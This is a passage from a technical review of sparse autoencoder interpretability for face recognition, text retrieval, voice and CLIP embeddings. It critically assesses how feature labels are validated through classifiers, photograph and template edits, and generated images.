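A score well above both baselines doesn't mean that the images share only one concept. Photographs of older men with beards may also share grey hair, dark suits and plain backgrounds, and the feature could respond to any of these. The opposite error is just as likely. A good eyeglasses feature should be active on men and women of every age, whose faces otherwise have little in common, so it may score lower than a feature for one narrow type of face, although its label is simpler and more accurate. Choosing features by their monosemanticity score would therefore favour types of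 people over attributes such as glasses or an open mouth. A second face recognition model would be especially unsuitable for measuring similarity, because it is trained to give similar embeddings to photographs of the same person.

Concept agreement avoids some of these problems, but SCOUT uses CLIP both to choose the example images and to grade the features. Suppose CLIP tends to mistake short grey hair for baldness. The "bald" examples will include many grey-haired men, the search may select a feature for grey hair, and CLIP will score that feature's top images as showing baldness. Todorov's team keep a separate set of phrases for measuring the effect of later edits. The separate phrases protect against quirks of wording, but the same CLIP model scores both sets, so it can repeat the visual mistake.

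Training on a score creates a similar conflict. Nasiri-Sarvi's team added the monosemanticity score to the training loss. In a BatchTopK SAE on CLIP embeddings, this raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.51 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. As a check based on human labels, they also measured the share of each feature's active images that belonged to its most common class. For faces, such training would push the dictionary towards groups that the judging model recognises, so the features would no longer show how the recognition model alone organises faces.

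A separate attribute classifier trained on human labels would be a better second check than another set of CLIP phrases. For concepts that no classifier covers, a person can check a random 100 of the 10,000 images in a few minutes. If 80 of them fit the label, the true share among all 10,000 is probably between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to detect a label that rests mainly on CLIP's mistakes.

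## Testing a label by changing the image or the embedding

Even a coherent set of top images doesn't show which of their shared attributes drives the feature. To find out, a researcher has to change one attribute and see whether the activation changes too. Rot and colleagues edited photographs and generated artificial ones, while Todorov and colleagues edited the templates. Rot's team also ran attribute classifiers on the unaltered top images as a second check on the label.

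### A second opinion from classifiers

Rot's team estimated age with FairFace, and race and gender with DeepFace, on each feature's 256 top and 256 bottom images. For attributes with no reliable classifier, they used CLIP with descriptive phrases.

| Feature | Attribute | Top images | Bottom images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants | Aged 0 to 2 | 239 | 0 |
| Older men, beards | Aged 60 or over | 256 | 10 |
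| Young male Asians | Asian | 250 | 48 |
| Young male Asians | Male | 244 | 145 |
| Young male Asians | Under 30 | 256 | 151 |
| Bald white men | White | 172 | 92 |
| Baseball caps | CLIP probability above 0.8 | 234 | 20 |

FairFace put the other 17 "Infants" images in its next age bracket, 3 to 9. The weakest result is for "Bald white men", where DeepFace classed only 67% of the faces as white, although 98% of survey respondents had agreed with the label. Either DeepFace misclassifies many of these faces, or "bald men" would be a better label. Rot's team report no classifier result for the "bald" part of this label, or for the beards in "Older men, beards".

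Rot's team write that none of the bottom images for caps shows a baseball cap, yet CLIP gave 20 of them a probability above 0.8, which suggests that its probabilities can be unreliable. The team also used a different CLIP threshold for each feature (0.2, 0.7 and 0.8) and don't explain how they chose them. For "Caricatures, comics", the drawings fall at the low end of a scale that is supposed to show the probability of a caricature, so the scale is presumably reversed.

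Researchers can also use classifiers to check for explanations that the label leaves out. Rot's team estimated the angle of every head and found no significant difference between top and bottom images. The average angles are close, but the standard deviation for "Baseball caps" is 28 degrees in the top images and 20 in the bottom ones. For "Bald white men", it is 17 degrees in the top images and 28 in the bottom ones. The cap feature may therefore respond more readily to turned heads, or people in caps may face the camera less often.

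A classifier can't distinguish these possibilities, however accurate it is, because it works on the same photographs that suggested the label, including the 77 of one man among the top images for "Older men, beards".

### Editing the photograph

For five features, Rot's team edited photographs to remove the labelled attribute (for bald men, they added hair), then ran the original and edited versions through the recognition model and the SAE. They used 62 pairs of photographs for bindis and 16 for each of the other four features.

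| Edit | Activation before | Activation after | Active features before and after | Similarity of the two templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove beard | 1.67 | 0.00 | 942, 940 | 0.73 |
| Add hair | 0.47 | 0.02 | 199, 199 | 0.75 |
| Remove cap | 1.52 | 0.00 | 942, 941 | 0.68 |
| Remove glasses | 0.17 | 0.002 | 302, 300 | 0.88 |
| Remove bindi | 1.73 | 0.39 | 942, 941 | 0.58 |
| Average | 1.12 | 0.08 | 665, 664 | 0.72 |

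Comparing paired images gives much better evidence than a grid of top images, because the person, pose and background are supposed to stay the same within each pair. Four of the five features switched off almost completely. With only 16 pairs, a feature that switched off in all of them could still fail to switch off in about one in six other photographs.

The bindi feature kept 23% of its activation on average, and the amount varied widely between photographs. The feature may also respond to something else about the women who wear bindis, or the edits may have left traces. Rot's team don't report how many people the 62 photographs show, which would help to know because 92 of the feature's top 256 images show one person.

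#### Did the edit change only one thing?

Rot's team checked for side effects by counting the active features. The count fell by at most two. They conclude that in most cases only the labelled feature switched off, and they take this as a sign of "highly disentangled representations".

The count can't support that conclusion. The "Bald white men" feature comes from a TopK autoencoder, where the count is fixed in advance, so it stays the same even if the edit replaces every active feature. (The reported 199 is also puzzling, because the team give k = 400 for this autoencoder.) In the JumpReLU autoencoder, about 940 features seem to be active on every face, so the count barely changes there either.

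The similarities in the last column show that much more changed. The templates for the beard edit have a length of about 22 and a cosine similarity of 0.73, so removing the beard moved the template by about

22 × √(2 − 2 × 0.73) = 16.

If the beard feature's dictionary vector has length one, switching the feature off accounts for a move of only 1.67. This autoencoder reconstructs templates almost perfectly, so the rest of the change must be in the activations of other features. Those features stayed active but changed in strength, so counting active features doesn't detect their changes.

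Some of that change may come from the editing tool. Removing a bindi alters a few pixels on the forehead, yet it lowered the similarity to 0.58. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine distance of 0.37, or a similarity of 0.63, between LFW photographs of the same person in another AdaFace model. Removing the bindi therefore moved the template about as far as using a different photograph of the same person would.

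The average similarities are above the recognition thresholds of 0.25 for AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace, so Rot's team conclude that the model still recognises the person. But the bindi similarities have a standard deviation of 0.21, so if they follow a bell curve, about four of the 62 edited photographs would no longer match their originals.

A sham edit would separate the effect of removing the bindi from the effect of the editing software. The same software could remove a mole or an earring from the photographs, or redraw the forehead without changing it. If the bindi feature's activation also drops after a sham edit, the software is at least partly responsible.

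It would also be better to record how every feature changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) does this for a driving model. A vision-language model proposes a single change to the scene in front of the car, and an image editor makes it. The researchers then subtract each SAE feature's original activation from its new one and trace how the changes affect the planned route. For faces, ranking these differences would show whether the beard feature changed more than the others or was only one of hundreds that changed.

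#### A beard, or an older man with a beard?

Removing beards from photographs of older men can't show whether age matters, because every photograph in the test shows an older man. A feature for beards and a feature for older men with beards would both fall to zero. Separating them takes four kinds of photograph:

| | Beard | No beard |
|---|---|---|
| Older man | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Younger man | Not tested | Not tested |

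Younger men with beards should activate the feature about as strongly as older ones if it represents beards, but hardly at all if it represents older men with beards. The younger bearded men among the bottom images are only weak evidence, because they are different people in different photographs.

A researcher could start with one photograph each of 30 older men with beards and 30 younger men without, then edit the photographs to add or remove beards and change the men's apparent age. Each man should appear in all four combinations of age and beard, so that differences between the men cancel out and every combination includes edited pictures.

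The test should use the feature's score before the SAE applies its threshold. Suppose age adds 0.8 to the score, a beard adds 0.9, and the threshold is 1.2. Only an older man with a beard passes the threshold, with a score of 1.7, so judging by activations alone, the feature seems to detect the combination. But before the threshold, an older man without a beard scores 0.8 and a younger man with one scores 0.9, which shows that age and beard contribute separately.

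Bias researchers already build grids like this. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) uses "transects", grids of synthetic faces in which a different attribute changes along each axis. People then annotate every face to measure what changed, because image generators often change more than intended. Leroy's team warn that one transformation can affect several attributes, such as age and hair colour. If ageing a face also turns the beard grey, the grid needs another row in which only the colour changes. People also checked whether changing one of the six attributes in CausalFace, a synthetic dataset used in *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), altered the others.

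Leroy's team generated more than 120,000 synthetic face images in which only one attribute varies at a time. They verified that the variants of a face were no further apart in template space than photographs of one person normally are. An age edit that fails this check has probably changed the person's apparent identity as well as their age.

These tests all require someone to think of the right attribute to edit. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) instead trace a feature's activation back to the parts of the image that cause it. In a CLIP model, one feature seemed to respond to open mouths but also depended on the eyes and nose, so "roaring face" was a better label. They confirmed such findings by inserting image patches and watching the activation recover. The same method could show whether the "Older men, beards" feature also depends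 on the forehead and eyes, which would suggest that it responds partly to age.

### Generating an image that activates the feature

Activation maximisation works in the opposite direction. Rather than changing a photograph and measuring the feature, it searches for the picture I that activates the feature most:

I* = argmax (a(I) − R(I))

Here a is the activation and R is an optional penalty on unrealistic pictures. The software starts from noise and adjusts the picture in small steps that raise the activation.

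Adjusting the pixels directly rarely produces a convincing face. Rot's team got their best results with the deep image prior, in which an untrained network generates the image and the search adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels. Even without training, the structure of such a network favours the local patterns of natural images.

The search failed for about 20% of randomly sampled AdaFace features and 75% of SwinFace features. Of the eight features that Rot's team had named in each model, it produced a picture for six from AdaFace and two from SwinFace. The team suggests that AdaFace does better because a convolutional network has the structure of images built in, whereas a transformer has to learn it.

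The search's success or failure is not good evidence about a label. The search found no picture for "Eyeglasses", although removing glasses from photographs switched that feature off. It found a coherent picture for 80% of random AdaFace features, but Rot's team could interpret relatively few features, so coherent pictures must be common even for features that nobody can name.

Survey respondents who had seen the intended pattern in the photographs also judged whether the artificial picture matched it. All of them said it did for "Infants" and "Caricatures, comics", 88% for "Young male Asians", 87% for "Older men, beards", 70% for "Bald white men" and 47% for "Bindi". These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because people had just seen the photographs and knew what to look for. A fairer test would ask them to match the eight pictures to the eight sets of photographs, where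 a random guess would be right one time in eight.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2023) give a more basic reason for caution. They studied Inception-V1, an image classifier in which each last-layer unit stands for a known class, such as "cat". If the picture generated for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the picture's activations were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of other classes were. The similarity increased only in the later layers.

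Geirhos's team also built a network whose units respond normally to photographs, but running the search on those units produces arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa. The change reduced the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least can't guarantee a correct prediction of its response to any other input. They recommend using generated pictures to explore ideas rather than to confirm them.

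They didn't test the deep image prior or face models, but their check would be easy to repeat. A researcher could compare the generated infant's template and earlier-layer activations with those of real infants and adults. Rot's examiners saw the generated picture while choosing a label, so the picture can't serve as independent support for that label.

### Editing the template

Todorov's team skip the photograph and change the template directly. To strengthen feature n, they add its dictionary vector dₙ, scaled to length one, and scale the result back to length one:

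x′(α) = (x + αdₙ) / ‖x + αdₙ‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit. A negative α weakens the feature, but Todorov's team don't assume this produces the opposite concept, such as thick hair for a baldness feature.

They then use one of two kinds of decoder to turn the edited template into a picture. The DeepFace Decoder is a small network that predicts the picture directly and takes about a day to train for each recognition model. Arc2Face is a diffusion model that generates detailed faces from ArcFace templates, so it works with only one of the four recognition models.

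CLIP scores the pictures before and after the edit, and the gain is the difference between the two scores. For this scoring, SCOUT replaces the phrases it used to choose the feature with five new positive and five new negative ones. It uses every combination of three positive and three negative phrases and averages the 100 results.

In a test with 100 LFW templates, the gain for "bald" rose with α for all four recognition models. At α = 0.4, the average gain ranged from 0.283 to 0.527 across the models, where 1 is the largest possible change. For four other concepts, the team decoded the same edited templates with both decoders. The gains differed in size between decoders but always went in the same direction, so a quirk of one decoder is unlikely to explain them.

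#### How natural is the edit?

An α of 0.4 is a large change, about three times a typical activation. The copy accounts for about 60% of the template's squared length, so if its 32 active features have similar strengths and point in unrelated directions, a typical activation is around √(0.6/32) = 0.14. The baldness feature may well reach 0.4 on a very bald person, but Todorov's team don't report its normal range. Setting α to the feature's average activation on bald people would show what it does at a realistic strength.

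Gu and colleagues multiply the feature's existing activation in an image by a chosen factor, then add only the resulting change to the original embedding. This preserves the information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Because the size of the edit depends on the existing activation, moderate edits stay closer to the normal range, but the method can't add an inactive feature, whose activation is zero. For example, it could reduce baldness in a bald person's template but couldn't add it to the template of someone who isn't bald.

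#### What does the gain measure?

A decoder turns the edited template into a picture and CLIP scores the picture, without using the recognition model. The gain therefore depends on what the decoder and CLIP learned from their own training images. If the baldness direction mainly represents "older man", a decoder may draw an older man with less hair, because older men tend to have less hair. A second decoder could easily make the same association. Scoring the pictures for age and gender as well would reveal this, but SCOUT scores only the concept the user asked for.

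CLIP also chose the concept's example images, so using new phrases doesn't protect against CLIP's visual mistakes, such as detecting a cap on someone who isn't wearing one. People could judge the 100 pairs of decoded pictures in a few minutes, without knowing which picture in each pair was edited.

The experiment also needs other directions for comparison, because an intervention can work without showing that the proposed feature is the reason. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, sum up this problem as "Validation is not identification". They describe an earlier study by Makelov and colleagues that changed a language model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a feature's supposed direction. Pushing them along a perpendicular direction had the same effect.

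It would be useful to compare SCOUT's edit with edits along random directions, other SAE features, and the difference between the average templates of bald and non-bald people. Random directions should produce almost no gain. If the difference between averages works as well as the SAE feature, the edit confirms that the feature's direction is related to baldness but gives no reason to prefer the feature over that difference.

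#### The comparison with image editors

Todorov's team compared SCOUT with StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, which edit pictures. Both convert a photograph into the internal code of an image generator, change the code and generate a new picture. The recognition model then computes a new template. Each cell below gives the largest gain that a method reached on celebrity photographs, followed by the similarity between the templates before and after the edit:

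| Concept | SCOUT | StyleCLIP | W+ Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.96, 0.49 | 0.88, 0.55 |
| Smiling | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.93, 0.71 | 0.96, 0.66 |
| East Asian | 0.53, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.12 | 0.69, 0.46 |

SCOUT changes the template much less for a similar gain, except for "East Asian", where its gain is also clearly smaller. Each curve continues until fewer than 10% of the combinations of photograph and recognition model can reach that gain, so the largest gains come only from the photographs that responded best.

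The comparison also favours SCOUT in one important way. For the image editors, the similarity includes everything that happens when the recognition model processes the new picture. For SCOUT, it is just the distance that the formula moved the template. If the dictionary vector is at right angles to the template, the similarity is

x·x′ = 1 / √(1 + α²),

or 0.98 for α = 0.2, 0.93 for α = 0.4 and 0.71 for α = 1. It would be the same for a direction with no meaning at all.

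Todorov's team consider the comparison generous to the image editors, because the editors start from a regenerated picture rather than the original photograph. That removes some of the generator's errors, but the similarities are still obtained differently. For a fair comparison, the recognition model would have to process SCOUT's decoded pictures too. Rot's photograph edits suggest that the result could then be quite different. Adding hair to bald men lowered the similarity to 0.75, whereas SCOUT's strongest baldness edits left it at 0.91. The two studies used different photographs and edited in opposite directions, but a real change in hair may move a template much further than SCOUT's edit does.

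#### Does the edited template still match?

For LFW pairs showing the same person, Todorov's team edited one template with α = 1 and left the other alone. They repeated this for every feature in the dictionary:

| Model | Missed matches before | Average after | Worst feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-iR50 | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
| ADA-ViT | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| SWIN-T | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.67% |
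| ARC-iR100 | 0.27% | 0.42% | 0.63% |

The team describe verification as essentially unchanged, since the largest increase is 0.50 percentage points. That is small in absolute terms, but it more than triples the number of missed matches for ADA-ViT. The threshold is also lenient, because it accepts one in 100 pairs of different people. A system that searches a large database would need a much stricter one.

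Suppose two photographs of one person have a similarity of 0.40, and the edit direction is at right angles to both templates. With α = 1, the similarity falls to 0.40 / √2 ≈ 0.28. The pair still matches at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.35. Repeating the test with thresholds set to allow one false match in 10,000 or 100,000 would show how much of the reported stability comes from the lenient threshold.

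Todorov's team don't report false matches after the edit, which matter if someone edits many templates the same way. If two strangers' templates are at right angles to each other and to the edit direction, adding the same vector to both with α = 1 raises their similarity from 0 to 0.5, enough for a match under Rot's thresholds. With α = 0.4, it rises only to 0.14.

### Which tests bear on the recognition model's decisions?

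Of the four tests, editing photographs comes closest to explaining why a system accepts or rejects a pair of faces, because the real recognition model processes each edited photograph. The test can show that a beard affects both the feature and the template, but not that the beard affects the match through that feature.

Template editing ranks second. It changes the numbers that the system compares, but Todorov's team used the matching test to show that edits do little harm, and took their evidence for the labels from decoders and CLIP. Classifiers come third because they can confirm only that an attribute and an activation occur together in real photographs. Generated pictures come last because, although they pass through the recognition model, they may activate it in ways that no photograph would.

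Stevens and colleagues tested labels by suppressing features and checking how a model's decisions changed. They suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP's internal activations for a photograph of a blue jay, and added back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. A classifier using the altered activations changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. In another experiment, they suppressed a "sand" feature in a model that labels each part of a scene. The model relabeled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" or "water", while its labels for the rest of the scene hardly changed. Both results are what we would expect from the feature labels, and we don't need a decoder or second model to interpret them.

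Beards are a good candidate for a face version because they are known to affect matching. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) reports that pairs of photographs score lower on average when only one shows facial hair than when both do or neither does. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) found that similarity falls as the difference in the amount of facial hair increases, whether the photographs show the same man or different men.

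The test would use pairs of photographs in which the same man has a beard in one and none in the other. A researcher would remove the beard feature from the bearded template and compute the similarity again. If the feature accounts for the beard's effect on the similarity, the similarity should rise more than it does after removing other features of equal strength. For pairs without beards, the feature should be inactive, so removing it should not change the similarity.

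Removing the beard from the photograph turned the template by 43 degrees, and FaceMINT's beard feature could explain only a small part of that change. The feature's activation was 1.67 in a template of length 21.8, so removing it can turn the template by at most 4.4 degrees and change a similarity by no more than about 0.08.

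## Applying the procedure to text, voice and general image embeddings

A sparse autoencoder receives only lists of numbers, so it trains in the same way on the embedding of a face, a research abstract or a phone call. How easily a feature can be interpreted depends on the type of data. A language model can label a text feature by reading the texts that activate it. With voices, even people who listen to the recordings that activate a feature often can't tell what those recordings have in common.

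### Research abstracts

For *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Charles O'Neill's team collected about 425,000 abstracts, 272,000 from astronomy and 153,000 from the machine learning branch of computer science. An OpenAI model turned each one into 1,536 numbers. The team trained separate TopK autoencoders for the two fields and concentrated on three sizes:

| Active features (k) | Dictionary size | Unexplained, astronomy | Unexplained, computer science |
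|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,072 | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| 32 | 6,144 | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| 64 | 9,216 | 11.8% | 12.4% |

With 32 active features, these autoencoders miss about half as much as SCOUT's do, although the embeddings are three times as long.

The team reports that no autoencoder had dead features at the end of training, but this is inconsistent with its figures for at least one of the other sizes it tried. In the astronomy autoencoder with 12,288 features and k = 16, the base-10 logarithm of a feature's density averages −6.27. A feature active on just one of the 271,492 abstracts would have a value of −5.43, so for the average to be lower than that, some features must never be active.

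Two language models label the features and check the labels:

1. GPT-4o reads the five abstracts that activate a feature most, along with some random abstracts that don't activate it.
2. It lists topics that the five share, crosses out any that also appear in the inactive abstracts, and sums up the rest in at most eight words.
3. The smaller GPT-4o mini reads the label and one new abstract at a time. It gives its confidence that the feature is active, from −1 to +1. It does this for three active and three inactive abstracts, all chosen at random.
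4. The score is the correlation between these six confidences and the truth.

Suppose GPT-4o mini gives the active abstracts 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2, and the inactive ones −0.9, −0.7 and −0.8. The −0.2 is a low-confidence mistake, and the correlation is 0.88. The median feature scored between 0.85 and 0.98 in astronomy, depending on the autoencoder, and between 0.65 and 0.71 in computer science. Scores were higher for autoencoders with a smaller k and a smaller dictionary, probably because smaller autoencoders learn broader topics that are easier to name.

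Six abstracts are too few to judge any single label, because a judge who picked three of the six at random would get them all right one time in 20. The medians are more reliable because they cover thousands of features, but the test is easy. Randomly chosen abstracts that don't activate the feature will mostly be about other topics, so the label "black holes" could score well even if the feature responds only to spinning black holes.

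A weak judge model can also cause a low score. On 50 features, replacing the judge with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered the correlations considerably, regardless of which model wrote the labels.

Some features seem to follow spelling rather than meaning. When the team searched larger dictionaries for versions of the feature for "Luminous Blue Variables" (LBVs), a type of star, it also found features for Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi (LTB) models and Lyman Break Galaxies (LBGs). The three subjects have little in common except similar abbreviations. Similarly, an astronomy feature for "substructure" in dark matter and galaxies pointed in almost the same direction as a computer science feature for "subgraphs".

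#### Families of features

Large dictionaries split broad topics into narrow ones, so O'Neill's team tried to regroup the related features. They counted how often each pair of features was active on the same abstract, linked the pairs that often occurred together, and pointed each link from the more common feature to the rarer one. This produced families of typically five to seven features, with a broad parent and several narrower children. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family whose overall description also predicted activity well.

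In a real hierarchy, child features should occur with their parent much more often than with one another. They did so about 11 times as often in the smallest astronomy autoencoder, but only 1.2 times as often in the largest computer science one. The method requires only saved activations, so a face study could use it to test whether features for eyeglasses and sunglasses belong together.

#### Steering a search

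The team also edited features to change search results. For each of 50 real queries per field, they switched off one active feature, switched on an unrelated one, and retrieved the ten nearest papers before and after the edit. A language model then compared the two lists and chose, from five options, which feature had gone up or down. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query's text to achieve the same change. When the edited query had a similarity of 0.75 to the original, editing features gave about 20% higher accuracy than rewriting.

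This is stronger evidence for the labels than SCOUT's pictures, which a decoder has to draw, because the output here is the search result itself. But the team used only features whose labels had already scored above 0.9, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. They also set feature activations as high as 5, although the average is between 0.05 and 0.13, and the strongest of these edits would overwhelm the query.

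### How much search quality survives

Unlike either face study, *Decoding Dense Embeddings* tests whether rebuilt embeddings still work for their original task. The researchers trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on 8.8 million passages and half a million queries, each embedded as 768 numbers by the search model SimLM. They then ran the search with rebuilt embeddings in place of the originals.

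The main score is an average across queries. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of its first correct passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten. For example, a query whose first correct passage ranks second scores 0.5.

| Embeddings | Unexplained | Average score | Correct passages in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.411 | 98.6% |
| Rebuilt, k = 32 | 19% | 0.328 | 96.4% |
| Rebuilt, k = 64 | 15% | 0.347 | 97.3% |
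| Rebuilt, k = 128 | 11% | 0.371 | 98.0% |

The correct passage almost always stays in the top 1,000 but often drops from the top few results. This suggests that SCOUT could have trouble with face identification, because its copies miss 31 to 41% of the template and the server must rank the right person first.

The labels, written by a language model for the k = 32 autoencoder, performed well in two tests with human annotators. Given only a passage's active features and their strengths, annotators picked that passage out of ten 94% of the time. They also predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a query in 90 to 94% of cases. The nine alternatives in the first task were random, so recognising the general topic would usually be enough. In the second, annotators could also read the passages, and a comparison group without labels would show how much the labels helped.

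The same features can also serve as a search index, as words do in a conventional search engine. With up to 65 features stored per passage, this index scored 0.368, compared with 0.183 for BM25, the standard word-matching method. It can find a passage about the "uterus" for a query about the "womb", which word matching alone would miss.

#### Later work on text

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (*Latent Terms*, 2026) point out that this index falls well short of SimLM's own search and that the autoencoder was trained on the same collection it was used to search. They instead train their autoencoder on general web text, using the vectors a search model computes for each word or part of a word before combining them into one embedding. Each vector activates 16 of 32,768 features, and their index adds up each feature's activations over the whole text. They tested two models that normally compare one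 embedding per text, and for both, searching by features matched or beat the model's own search.

The result suggests that combining the vectors loses information that a search could use. But these features describe an earlier stage of the model, so we can't use them to determine what the final embedding contains. The closest equivalent for faces would be the grid of image features inside the recognition network, just before it computes the template.

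Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, repeat O'Neill's labelling test on medical texts under stricter conditions. They test each label only on passages from articles that were not used to write it, and reuse the labels unchanged on five other collections. The correlation was 0.44 on the original collection and 0.23 to 0.33 on the others. Their judge was also much smaller than O'Neill's, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the stricter test.

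Their most useful control replaces the language model's labels with lists of words that are unusually common in the texts activating each feature. On the original collection, these lists scored 0.439 and the language model's labels scored 0.440, so much of the labelling for text amounts to noticing repeated words. The score was only 0.31 when the judge saw example texts instead of a label. Five medical experts did much better, judging 27 of 30 cases correctly from the labels, but the features they judged came from the 60 with the best automatic scores.

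One of their examples shows how features can explain a search error. The query was about which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a type of drug. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth because it strongly activated features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance. The passage with the answer ranked 23rd. It activated the "infant health" feature, but it did not contain the words "laboratory" or "monitoring", and the features for laboratories and surveillance stayed at zero.

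The explanation applies to a search that compares the sparse activations directly, not to the original embedding model. Bouchacourt and Brison also trained the autoencoder to bring queries closer to their correct documents. With 64 active features, this improved search on the training collection but made it worse than the original embeddings on all five others. The features therefore reflect the medical training data as well as the embedding model.

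*Xetrieval* (2026) also uses labelled features to explain why a document matches a query. Another model describes each document from three perspectives, and the method adds embeddings of these descriptions to encourage features that are easier to interpret.

### Voices

In *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025) studied Titanet, a speaker recognition model that reduces a few seconds of speech to 192 numbers. They trained autoencoders on 1.1 million embeddings from about 29,000 callers to customer support lines. They kept the dictionaries small, from 100 features upwards, because they lacked the data to train large ones.

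They began by listening to the recordings that activated each feature, just as the face studies look at top images. This mostly failed because the recordings had nothing obvious in common. So they worked backwards from labels to features, much as SCOUT does. They labelled recordings by hand, trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the features, and picked the feature the classifier weighted most heavily. Then they tested that feature alone on new speakers.

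| Target | Share of activations that were correct | Share of target recordings found |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish rather than English | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| Hold music rather than a voice | 92.3% | 99.1% |

These results come from an autoencoder with 200 features, 20 of them active at a time. The test sets contained equal numbers of each kind of recording. If only 5% of calls were in Spanish, about 87% of the Spanish feature's activations would be correct at the same error rates.

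"Spanish" may also be the wrong label. Pluth and colleagues found that 91% of the false alarms seemed to be native Spanish speakers talking in English. That figure must come from a larger set of recordings, because the test set would have produced only about three false alarms. Still, it suggests that the feature responds partly to accent, which would make sense in a model trained to recognise speakers rather than words. Recordings of the same bilingual people speaking both languages would show whether the feature responds to accent, language or both.

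The study also contains a clear case of splitting. In most autoencoders with 300 or more features, the best Spanish feature detected only about 70% of Spanish recordings, because a separate feature detected most of the men. Women were the speakers in 279 of the 400 Spanish test recordings (70%). Pluth and colleagues did not search for a feature for gender alone, since annotators had found gender hard to label from the voice. They found no feature for English. Most of the training calls were in English, so English seems to serve as the autoencoder's default, with features marking only departures from it.

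To test the Spanish feature's effect, they set it to +1 in English recordings and −1 in Spanish ones, then compared the rebuilt embeddings with the average Spanish and English embeddings. A positive score means closer to Spanish:

| Recordings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.16 | −0.52 |
| English | −0.09 | 0.48 |

The edits shift the scores in the expected direction, but by far too much. The edited English recordings score three times as high as real Spanish ones.

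#### Do sparse features suit voices?

Wu and colleagues argue against using sparse autoencoders for voices, because language has thousands of distinct concepts, whereas earlier studies of voices found only a few dozen descriptions in common use, such as "dark" or "bright", and most voices fall between the extremes. Their method therefore uses 35 components that are all available for every voice and vary by degree.

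In a test with 25 listeners, participants heard three speakers with high values and three with low values for each component, then sorted new speakers into the two groups. They were right 83.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for PCA, 49.0% for an older method with sparse on-or-off dimensions, and 50% expected from guessing.

The result supports continuous components but doesn't rule out sparse autoencoders. The older method is not an SAE, and an SAE's activations also vary by degree. Wu's team also chose its 35 dimensions by their effect on recognition, not by how easy they were to hear. The new speakers came from the extreme ends of each component, where differences are largest. Some listeners described components as "slower-paced female" or "male, creaky voice", so people may often have needed to hear only whether the speaker was a man or a woman.

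Audio features can be interpreted using measurements instead of listening. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relates SAE features to pitch, loudness and timbre, which software can compute from a recording. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses accent labels and trains a classifier on the sparse activations for whole utterances. A follow-up with the same main title (2026) decomposes each short frame of audio separately and also covers age and gender.

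### General photographs

CLIP offers a shortcut for naming features because it embeds words and pictures in the same space. Zaigrajew and colleagues compare each dictionary vector with CLIP's embeddings of common words from image captions, without needing to look at any pictures. They accept a name if three conditions hold:

- The cosine similarity between the word and the dictionary vector is above 0.42.
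- The best word scores at least twice as high as the next best.
- No other feature matches the word better.

In the main autoencoder, which turns 768 numbers into 6,144 features, only 140 features (2.3%) passed the test. Their names include "smile", "heart", "trio" and "germany". But the test is bound to miss many good features. For example, the word list contains "blue", "bleu" and "blau", so a feature for blue could easily fail the second condition.

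The threshold of 0.42 has no meaning outside this study. The method that Zaigrajew's team followed subtracts the SAE's centre from the word embeddings, but the team chose not to. When they tried subtracting it, even the best matches scored only about 0.2.

Rejected names show why the checks are necessary. One feature's best match was "hl", narrowly ahead of "hri", and its top captions began with words such as "hard", "hawk" and "harbour", so it seems to respond to the letter h. But a name can pass all three conditions and still be slightly wrong. The top captions for "alcoholic" are about beer and bottles, so "alcohol" would be a better label.

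This autoencoder is not very sparse. The paper uses "L0" for the share of features that are zero, and reports 0.829. About 1,050 features are therefore active per image, more than the 768 numbers they reconstruct. As expected with so many active features, less than 1% of the variance is unexplained. A plain TopK autoencoder with k = 64 left 17% unexplained but produced 238 accepted names.

#### Gender in CelebA

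Zaigrajew and colleagues then used their features to examine a classifier that predicts gender from CLIP embeddings of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They compared the activations of six named features between faces classified as male and faces classified as female. "Bearded" was strongly associated with male predictions and "glasses" moderately, while "blondes" was associated with female predictions.

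To check whether the classifier used these features, they increased each one in a photograph of a woman and another of a man, converted the result back to a CLIP embedding and ran the classifier again. The predictions moved in the directions the comparison had suggested. Leaning towards "male" because someone wears glasses is a learned shortcut, though associating beards with men is reasonable.

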